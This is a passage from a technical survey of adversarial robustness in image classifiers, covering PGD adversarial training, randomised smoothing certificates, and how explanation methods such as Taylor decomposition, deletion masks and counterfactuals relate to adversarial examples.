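$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the problem that PGD tries to solve, so each training step has three parts:

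1. PGD starts from a random point near each image in the batch and looks for a change that raises the current network's loss.
2. Backpropagation computes how the loss on the changed images, with their original labels, depends on the weights.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

The adjusted network may no longer fail on the same images, so the next step searches again.

The calculation in part 2 treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. A ReLU network is not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

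For a linear classifier with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the inner maximum has an exact solution. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can lower the signed score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so adversarial training works with

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the earlier example of a non-robust feature, one input value equals $y$, another equals $0.01\,y$, and the attacker can change each by 0.02. With positive weights, the worst-case score is $0.98\,w_1 - 0.01\,w_2$. A larger $w_2$ helps in ordinary training because the second value predicts the label. Adversarial training lowers $w_2$ to zero because the attacker can change the second value by more than its size, so any positive $w_2$ reduces the worst-case score.

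Deep networks need more capacity for adversarial training than for ordinary training. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares of allowed changes around them, in which case a robust boundary has to bend around the squares. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same architecture worked with ordinary training.

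Their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as a standard residual network. They trained it with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step search. Adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained copy lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%. This fits the explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features, since a network that no longer uses these features should not share the weakness.

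### What the training costs

The search slows training. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten-step search makes each training step require nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Mądry and colleagues' architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, almost eight points more than with adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined this loss for 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. For about half of them, he found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture:

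| Images | Budget | Networks compared | Average difference on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

The comparison is approximate, because the ordinary accuracies come from different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also used extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues conclude that some loss is inherent. The experiments on non-robust features suggest that this is because a network that gives up a predictive pattern has less information to work with. Other researchers argue that better methods can reconcile accuracy and robustness, and the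 loss has shrunk. On average, RobustBench's ImageNet networks from 2019 classified 62.6% of unchanged images correctly, and those from 2024 classified 77.4%, although newer architectures account for part of this improvement.

The protection is also mostly limited to the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that budget. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network did the same when the budget doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. The sharp fall just above 0.3 is not explained by the fact that some loss is unavoidable at large budgets, where an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

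A network trained against attacks in one norm can also be vulnerable to attacks in another. Training at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 prepares a network for changes of at most eight brightness steps per value. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can put the whole change into a single value and move it by 127 steps. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten robust CIFAR-10 networks. This figure needs checking because the review's list of networks gives the same preprint number for two different papers.

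### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The table shows Mądry and colleagues' network and the leading networks at three later dates, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Date | Unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Early 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

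The figure for early 2024 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. The network that led RobustBench in July 2026, also from 2024, has the same architecture but adds a step that *MeanSparse* (2024) describes. After adversarial training, this step averages each internal feature over the training set and blocks small variations around that average. An attacker's change affects a feature only if it moves the feature outside the blocked range.

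The blocked range is also flat, so a gradient search cannot determine which way to move a feature within it. Gradient masking could therefore account for part of the 1.6-point gain. AutoAttack reduces this risk somewhat because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

The leading RobustBench network on ImageNet in July 2026 was also a MeanSparse model. It classified 78.8% of unchanged photographs correctly and 62.1% after AutoAttack at 4/255. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 75.1% and 44.8% at 8/255. Bunzel notes that the newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024, so the slow rise since then may be partly due to a lack of new submissions.

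### The scaling study and its human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

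The fit indicated that the previous leading network was too large for its training budget. A network with fewer than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was almost one point more robust.

The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This is up to a billion times the computation used for the study's own best network, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. A different training method could also follow a different curve.

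To find out why a limit might exist, the group looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the changed images and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the changed images correctly. Assuming they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The group classed 727 of the changed images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a large budget allows such changes, and here AutoAttack produced them at a standard budget. An attacker facing a robust network can often succeed only by changing what the image shows. Counting these images as failures therefore makes robust networks look worse than they are. Without them,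 the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

The close match between the predicted limit and human accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people tested belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, which are only 32 × 32 pixels, so not every mistake was due to the attack. And AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network, not people, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness. The experiment shows that 100% is the wrong target for this test, without establishing that the target should be 90%.

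### Large vision models

Bartoldson and colleagues also gave the changed images to GPT-4, a large model that accepts images and text. It labelled 44% correctly, 20 percentage points fewer than the people did. AutoAttack made these images to fool a different network, so an attack on GPT-4 itself would probably have lowered its accuracy further. But the group reports no GPT-4 result for the original images, so part of the gap may come from the images' low resolution. The result is weak evidence about the newer models that have since replaced GPT-4.

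Training on very large datasets does not by itself remove adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the image-text model CLIP is vulnerable to them. Bartoldson and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would be practical for models of this size, because it is difficult even on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary training of such large models is already very expensive.

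*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models, including several versions of CLIP, the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, and the vision-language model PaliGemma. One of its tests uses ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other common defects. These defects are not designed to fool a particular model, so a good result on them does not guarantee resistance to a gradient search.

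### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used random noise to obtain a guarantee. Their smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that an existing classifier $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \, P\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big)$$

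Each value of the noise $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "dog", with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ returns "dog" for every input within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

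The proof covers every classifier that labels at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies "dog". Moving the input by $\delta$ also moves the cloud of copies, so some of them may land on the other side of a boundary. Cohen and colleagues showed that the share of "dog" labels falls most if the boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. In that case, the remaining share is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

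In the example, at least 75% of the copies are still labeled "dog" after a change of length 0.3. At length 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and "dog" may no longer be the majority label.

With more than two classes, the radius can be larger, because the votes against "dog" may be split among several classes. If the runner-up gets a share of at most $q$, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$. For σ = 0.5, $p$ = 0.6 and $q$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.38 instead of 0.13.

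The proof holds regardless of how $f$ works, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it. The method also works on large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact verification method that worked for networks with more than about 100,000 units, and of no other certified defence that was feasible on ImageNet.

Smoothing does not help a linear classifier. Its boundary is flat, so $p$ equals $\Phi$ of the distance to the boundary divided by σ, $R$ is exactly that distance, and $g$ gives the same labels as $f$. The benefit comes from irregular boundaries. A search may easily find a small pocket of errors close to a photograph, but few of the noisy copies fall in it, so it has little effect on the vote.

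The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. The network $f$ has to recognise objects through this noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Certified L2 radius | σ | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
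|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

### What the certificate does not cover

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, and the network $f$ on its own may remain vulnerable. It covers only whether the label stays the same, so if $g$ mislabels the original photograph, the guarantee applies to the wrong label. It does not cover an explanation shown with the label.

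Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same shares of votes would fail. The actual network may still withstand such a change, but the shares alone are not enough to prove it.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.23, and a larger radius would require more copies. Even an ordinary prediction takes about 100 evaluations of the network, according to *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019).

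The certified region is a ball in the L2 norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise, which can certify regions of other shapes. For large images, an L2 ball covers very little of the usual L-infinity budget. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 allows an equal change to all 150,528 values only if the change is less than a third of a brightness step. Covering the whole budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1. The certified 49% and the 62.1% under AutoAttack therefore measure accuracy under very different sets of changes.

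### Clearer gradients in robust networks

An ordinary network's input gradient often looks like noise when mapped, but in robust networks, gradients and the changes a search makes by following them tend to look more like objects. According to Woods and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues first showed this for large perturbations. When Tsipras and colleagues let a search go far beyond the change needed to switch an adversarially trained network's label, it added or removed features that people could recognise.

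Linear classifiers suggest why adversarial training makes gradient maps look less noisy. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, and adversarial training removes weights on input values that an attacker can easily overwrite. The faint, scattered entries that make a map look noisy are probably among those weights. Geometry also supports this, because a linear classifier without a constant term can have a boundary farther from an image only if its weights point more nearly along the image or directly away from it. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation for them.

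Woods and colleagues used such perturbations as explanations. They trained robust networks with a new penalty, then ran a targeted search towards each of the two most likely classes, or towards the predicted and the true class. Each changed image shows what would make the network more confident in the target class. They concluded that the network had mislabelled a tabby cat because its stripes and whiskers had too little contrast, and that it needed a clearer separation between cab and trailer to recognise a "trailer truck". They also changed a chest X-ray so that the network no longer classified a spot as a lung nodule, which shows a doctor what the decision depends on.

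Woods and colleagues compared these images with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks important regions using gradients at a late layer of the network. The searches often changed parts of the image outside these regions. They see this as a weakness of Grad-CAM, which approximates a nonlinear network by a linear one. But the two methods can disagree even if both are correct, because Grad-CAM locates the existing evidence for a class, while a targeted search can add new evidence elsewhere. The conclusions about whiskers and cabs are also interpretations of pictures. One could test them by editing only those parts and checking whether the prediction changes.

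The resemblance to real objects is also limited. Salvatore and colleagues' searches from random static rarely produced recognisable images, even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. In robust ImageNet networks, some samples showed recognisable textures and parts of objects. Searching from a photograph is easier because the photograph already supplies most of the structure.

### Whether clearer gradients are more faithful

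An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network does, whether or not it looks sensible. The relabelling experiment suggests that ordinary networks use faint patterns that help to predict the class. A gradient map that looks noisy may therefore be faithful, and a clean outline of a dog would hide some of the patterns the network uses.

A gradient describes a network exactly at only one input, and in an ordinary network it can become misleading a short distance away. Adversarial training lowers curvature and tends to produce fewer linear pieces, so the gradient stays accurate over a larger region. This is one good reason to expect gradients to be more faithful in robust networks. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in toy networks, which might make individual features easier to interpret.

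Clearer pictures are poor evidence for this benefit, because averaging can produce them without changing the network. Smilkov and colleagues, cited by Cohen and colleagues, averaged an ordinary classifier's gradients over many noisy copies of an image and obtained maps that were much easier to interpret. The average is the exact gradient of a smoothed score, so it describes a smoothed model rather than the original network's behavior at the original image. The original network may still respond to the faint patterns that the averaging removed.

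A robust network's explanations likewise apply only to that network, which may be much less accurate than an ordinary one. One of Woods and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 networks classified only 68.4% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 90.9% for an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. It was the more accurate of the two only when an attacker could change the pixels by more than about 0.013 on average (root-mean-square). People generally cannot see a change of that size. Woods and colleagues did not test their networks with gradient-free searches, so gradient masking may have exaggerated the networks' robustness. If a hospital used the robust network to explain the decisions of a more accurate ordinary one, its doctors might see explanations that do not match how the ordinary network works.

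## Explanation methods that run into adversarial examples

Some explanation methods change an input until the network's output changes, then present the change to the input as the reason for the original prediction. For example, a method might remove a few pixels so that a network stops predicting "dog", on the assumption that those pixels show what the network recognised as the dog. On a deep network, this search is often the same as the search for an adversarial example. It can end at an image that still plainly shows the dog but no longer gets the label, in which case the user learns very little about how the network recognises dogs.

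### Root points and the nearest root

Taylor decomposition splits a score among the input values by comparing the input with a root point, where the score is zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a photograph of a building. A good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The two images differ only in the building, so the building's pixels get the relevance.

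To find such a point automatically, they look for the valid image $\xi$ closest to the original that has a score of zero:

$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0$$

If $f$ is the margin, this is the search for the adversarial example with the smallest change. A solution does not have to make the building disappear.

Montavon and colleagues also require that the relevances add up to the score and that none is negative. They note that a map can meet both conditions without being meaningful, for example by spreading the score evenly over all pixels or assigning all of it to the first pixel.

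A linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, shows what can go wrong. The shortest route to a score of zero runs along the weights, as in DeepFool, so the nearest root is

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The relevance of each input value is its weight times the distance it moved:

$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = f(x)\, \frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

For a positive score, these relevances meet both conditions. But each input value's share of the score, $w_i^2 / \|w\|^2$, depends only on the weights, so every image gets the same map, scaled by its score.

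For example, the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ is 3 for both (1, 0) and (0, 3), although the two inputs have nothing in common:

| Input | Nearest root | Relevances from the nearest root | Relevances from the root (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, −0.3) | (2.7, 0.3) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 3) | (−0.9, 2.7) | (2.7, 0.3) | (0, 3) |

In the second input, only $x_2$ is present, but $x_1$ gets 90% of the relevance. The nearest root keeps most of $x_2$ and cancels its effect by making $x_1$ negative, just as an adversarial perturbation leaves the visible pattern in place and adds a small counter-pattern. If input values cannot be negative, the only root is (0, 0), and the relevance goes to $x_2$. This limit is not enough when some weights are negative, because the search can then add evidence against the class without leaving the valid range.

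In a photograph, the search can spread the counter-pattern so thinly over many thousands of values that the root point still shows the building.

### Why meaningful root points are hard to find

Samek and colleagues describe three difficulties with root points in deep networks. First, a prediction combines the effects of units that respond to very few inputs and units that respond to many, and a linear expansion around one root may not capture both. Second, shattered gradients make the explanation map noisy. When the researchers fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, an image network, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

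Third, the root point must be close to the data without being an adversarial example. A search can minimise distance, but there is no formula for checking whether the object is gone. That would take a person, or another model that recognises the object more reliably than the network under study.

### The pixel-flipping test

An explanation can also lead to an adversarial example without any search for a root. *Pixel-flipping* tests an attribution map by removing pixels from most to least relevant and recording the score after each removal. The faster the score falls, the more faithful the map is taken to be.

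Samek and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They filled in removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. They compared three methods:

- *Integrated gradients* multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference image by the average gradient along the line between the two images.
- *Occlusion* covers one patch at a time and measures how far the score drops.
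- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes the score back through the network, one layer at a time.

With integrated gradients, the score fell fastest at first, then levelled off. In one photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels took away most of the score, although the image looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had effectively created an adversarial example. With occlusion and LRP, the removals steadily destroyed the visible features until no evidence for the class was left.

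On one published account, integrated gradients picks out the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but does not identify the whole relevant pattern. Removing those pixels together resembles a single step of a gradient attack. The map therefore correctly marks pixels that matter, but it is a poor guide to what the network recognises as the dog in the published example. That example is a single photograph, so it does not show how often this happens.

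The result also shows a weakness in the test. If success is measured by how fast the score falls, a method that chose pixels purely to attack the model would do very well. Telling an attack from an explanation also requires checking what the image looks like after the removals and whether the score keeps falling.

### Root points for each layer

Montavon and colleagues' solution is *deep Taylor decomposition*, which expands each unit separately instead of searching for one root of the whole network. It redistributes the output's relevance to the layer below and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. A single ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active, so a simple formula gives its root without a search.

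The choice of root determines the rule for redistribution. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and receives input $x_i$ with weight $w_{ij}$, the nearest root gives the *w²-rule*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

This applies the linear formula above to each unit. The map can now vary between images because different images activate different units, but each unit still divides its relevance in fixed proportions.

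For inputs that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of earlier ReLU units, Montavon and colleagues look for a root only between the input and a copy in which every value with a positive weight is set to zero. This gives the *z⁺-rule*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The root now removes supporting evidence instead of adding counter-evidence. In the example with two input values, the rule gives (3, 0) and (0, 3), so only the value that is present gets relevance. A similar rule, the *z^B-rule*, covers pixels, whose values have a lower and an upper limit.

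Montavon and colleagues compared these methods on a network with one hidden layer of 400 units. Each image contained two MNIST digits, and the network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. A map based on the squared gradient put considerable relevance on the empty border. A search for the nearest root of the whole network produced selective maps that left out much of the score. The w²-rule's maps accounted for the whole score but were blurred and slightly misaligned with the digits. The z^B-rule's maps were also complete and blurred, but they lined up well with the digits. All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, so this shallow network was an easy test of whether root searches go wrong.

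### The 2022 critique of layer-wise root points

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory does not justify these maps. In a ReLU network, the Taylor expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear piece as the input. They prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge the region of valid roots.

They then tested whether the usual rules stay within this limit, using an untrained network with three layers of ten units and 1,000 random inputs. Under every rule, some roots had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another linear piece. Some roots gave exactly the same output as the input, so they could not explain that output. The test shows that the rules do not guarantee valid roots, but it does not measure the resulting errors in a trained image network.

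Two further proofs concern the freedom to choose roots. If each layer's root stays constant when the input changes slightly, the relevances become

$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The map then depends on the same noisy gradient that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid. If the roots vary with the input, their rate of change enters the formula, and a suitable choice can produce any map at all. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify every explanation is insufficient. This removes a reason to trust the maps, but it does not prove that a particular map is wrong.

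Their experiment with a question-answering network is more direct evidence of a problem. The network answered questions about pictures of simple objects with 93.5% accuracy. They made 1,000 maps with the z⁺-rule, which earlier researchers had praised for highlighting the right objects. When they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the correct one, the map did not visibly change. It did change when they changed the question, because the network combines the question with the image features before its final layers. The map could therefore highlight the right object without reflecting how those final layers reached the answer.

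The z⁺-rule uses only positive weights, and the product of many positive matrices quickly approaches a fixed pattern that later layers can only rescale. Using a different rule for the fully connected layers reduces the problem. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the maps then respond to the chosen class, but say they remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

Avoiding adversarial examples is not enough to show that an explanation method works, because a map that ignored the network and outlined the most prominent object would also avoid them.

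### Averaging over many reference points

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, replace the single root with many random reference points. They add noise to the image $N$ times to obtain points $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$ and average the results:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(x_i - z_i^{(n)}\big)\, \frac{\partial f(z^{(n)})}{\partial x_i}$$

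The noise must be small enough to keep the points close to the image, where the linear approximation holds, but large enough to spread them across many different linear pieces, so that the noise in the gradients averages out. Goh and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks. They report that its maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients and better at identifying pixels whose replacement lowered the score.

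The method avoids the search for a root, but it no longer serves the original purpose of splitting the score. Its derivation assumes that the score at each reference point is almost the same as at the image, so the relevances add up to roughly zero. If the score is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the random differences cancel, so every relevance approaches zero as $N$ grows. The averaged map therefore shows where the score is sensitive to noise, not why it is high.

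### Optimised deletion masks

Instead of ranking pixels by their gradients, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search directly for the smallest part of an image whose deletion lowers the class score. Their *mask* $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a value between 0, which deletes it, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with an average colour, adding noise or blurring it. If $\Phi(x, m)$ is the resulting image and $f_c$ the score of class $c$, the search minimises

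$$\lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big)$$

Fong and Vedaldi solve this optimization problem by gradient descent, which they describe as a local search. Like the objective in the first attack on AlexNet, theirs adds the size of the change to a term for the network's output.

A mask is more constrained than an ordinary attack. If it replaces deleted pixels with an average colour, it can only move each pixel towards that colour, but this is still enough to form a faint pattern. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 220 and the average is 120, deleting 5% of the pixel changes its brightness by five steps, which is within the usual budget of eight.

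The search found such patterns. In one photograph, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole the network was supposed to recognise. Sharp colour contrasts made artefacts easier to produce, so blurring caused fewer of them than noise or a constant colour. Fong and Vedaldi accepted that artefacts reveal something about a network but wanted to explain its behaviour on ordinary images.

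They made three changes to prevent these solutions:

- They optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it smoothly to cover the image.
- They added a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, known as *total variation*.
- They shifted the image slightly at random during the search, so that the mask could not depend on exact pixel positions.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes all three as protection against "adversarial solutions" and as key to the method's convincing pictures. What the explanation looks like therefore depends on them as well as on the deletion objective.

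Several checks suggest that the smoothed masks find relevant regions. Fong and Vedaldi turned the masks into simple shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores fell quickly with all three kinds of deletion, although they had optimised the masks for blurring. In a photograph of a truck, blurring the region the mask marked greatly reduced the "truck" score. Blurring the back bumper, which another method highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

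A small classifier could also tell from the masks alone whether an image was clean or an adversarial example made by a standard attack, with 93.6% accuracy. When Fong and Vedaldi applied each mask to its adversarial image, the network went back to its original label in 40.6% of 5,000 cases. These figures are weak evidence of how the masks would perform against an attacker who knows about them and designs the perturbation to evade them.

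Fong and Vedaldi found that the method failed on very small objects, which they attribute to the smoothness penalties. In one test, the highest point of the mask lay on the right object in 37.5% of cases, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image and 51.0% for the best competing method. They had not expected the method to do especially well, because the smallest region that lowers a score may be only part of an object, or something beside it. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", for instance, the mask marked the spoon instead of the jar.

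*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the score highest. It then reports the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. This avoids the need, present in earlier methods, to balance a penalty on mask size against the score.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) produces sparse, pixel-level masks. It defines a deletion explanation as the smallest region whose removal changes the model's output. Taken literally, this definition allows adversarial solutions. Strong smoothing would exclude many of them but also remove the fine detail, so these masks need another form of protection.

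### Images that maximise a class score

*Activation maximisation* explains a whole class instead of one prediction. It searches for an input that the network assigns to the class with as much confidence as possible. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the basic objective as

$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

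where $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$. The penalty favours inputs close to zero. For photographs, the results are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and they often look unnatural despite their high scores.

These results resemble the static-like pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014. They are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because there is no original image. But as with adversarial examples, a high score does not guarantee that the image shows the class.

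The connection becomes exact if the penalty measures distance from a particular photograph $x_0$. The objective is then

$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) - \eta \|x - x_0\|^2$$

which is a targeted adversarial attack with a penalty on the squared L2 distance. The tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller suggests this penalty as a way to study one region of the input space. It warns that with a large η, the result approaches $x_0$ and carries little information about the class. On a deep network, the search may also reach the class while still looking like $x_0$, and the result is then an adversarial example.

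### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have produced a different prediction. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), Wachter and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2017. They argued that such explanations help people understand, act on or contest a decision, and that the explanations satisfy the European data protection rules on automated decisions.

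For example, a bank's model rejects a loan application. The explanation might be that the model would have accepted it if the applicant had earned €5,000 more per year and had one loan fewer. To find such a statement, a search solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\, y'\big)$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures the change to the input and $d'$ measures how far the output is from $y'$. If $d$ is a norm and $d'$ is the network's loss, this is the objective of the 2013 attack on AlexNet, with $1/\lambda$ as the constant $c$.

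The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In his account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the possible world most similar to the actual one among those where S holds. Freiesleben notes that Lewis considered the vague notion of similarity the weak point of his theory. The search has the same weakness, because it has to measure the distance between two inputs. If it uses a pixel norm and starts from an image of a dog, the most similar image that the network labels "ostrich" is usually the same dog with faint noise. The statement "with this noise, the label would have been 'ostrich'" is true of the network, but it does not help a user who wants to know how the network distinguishes dogs from ostriches.

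Loan applications are less prone to this problem. They have few inputs, each with a meaning, so a change to the application is easy to interpret. Small changes also add up to much less over ten inputs than over the many thousands in a photograph.

### What separates the two

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and ask why only counterfactuals seem to explain anything. They attribute the difference to meaning, since "a higher salary" refers to something in the world and a list of altered pixel values does not. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

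In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be and check these limits on real datasets. They argue that the similarity raises fundamental questions about the design of counterfactual methods.

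Freiesleben argues that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in two ways. Only adversarial examples have to be misclassified, and counterfactuals should be as close to the original input as possible, a requirement that is looser for adversarial examples.

He illustrates the difference with the loan model. Suppose the model would also accept the applicant if she had two more pets. She could deceive the model by falsely reporting two more, or she could acquire the pets and report them accurately. The model receives identical numbers in both cases, so no calculation on those numbers alone can tell them apart.

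These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Pawelczyk and colleagues compare what the algorithms produce, while Freiesleben defines what counts as a counterfactual or an adversarial example. The same search can return a useful counterfactual for one input and an adversarial example for another. By Freiesleben's criteria, a single result can also be both, if it is the closest input with a different prediction and the new prediction is wrong. Such a result may be the right explanation for someone debugging a network, since it reveals a real weakness, but it is a poor one for a user who expects to see what distinguishes the classes.

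### Restricting the search to realistic images

If unrealistic changes are the problem, the search can favour inputs that resemble real data. In activation maximisation, Montavon, Samek and Müller replace the penalty on size with a model of the data's probability, $p(x)$, which they call an "expert":

$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Alternatively, the search can use a *generative model*, which turns a short list of numbers, the code $z$, into an image $g(z)$. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

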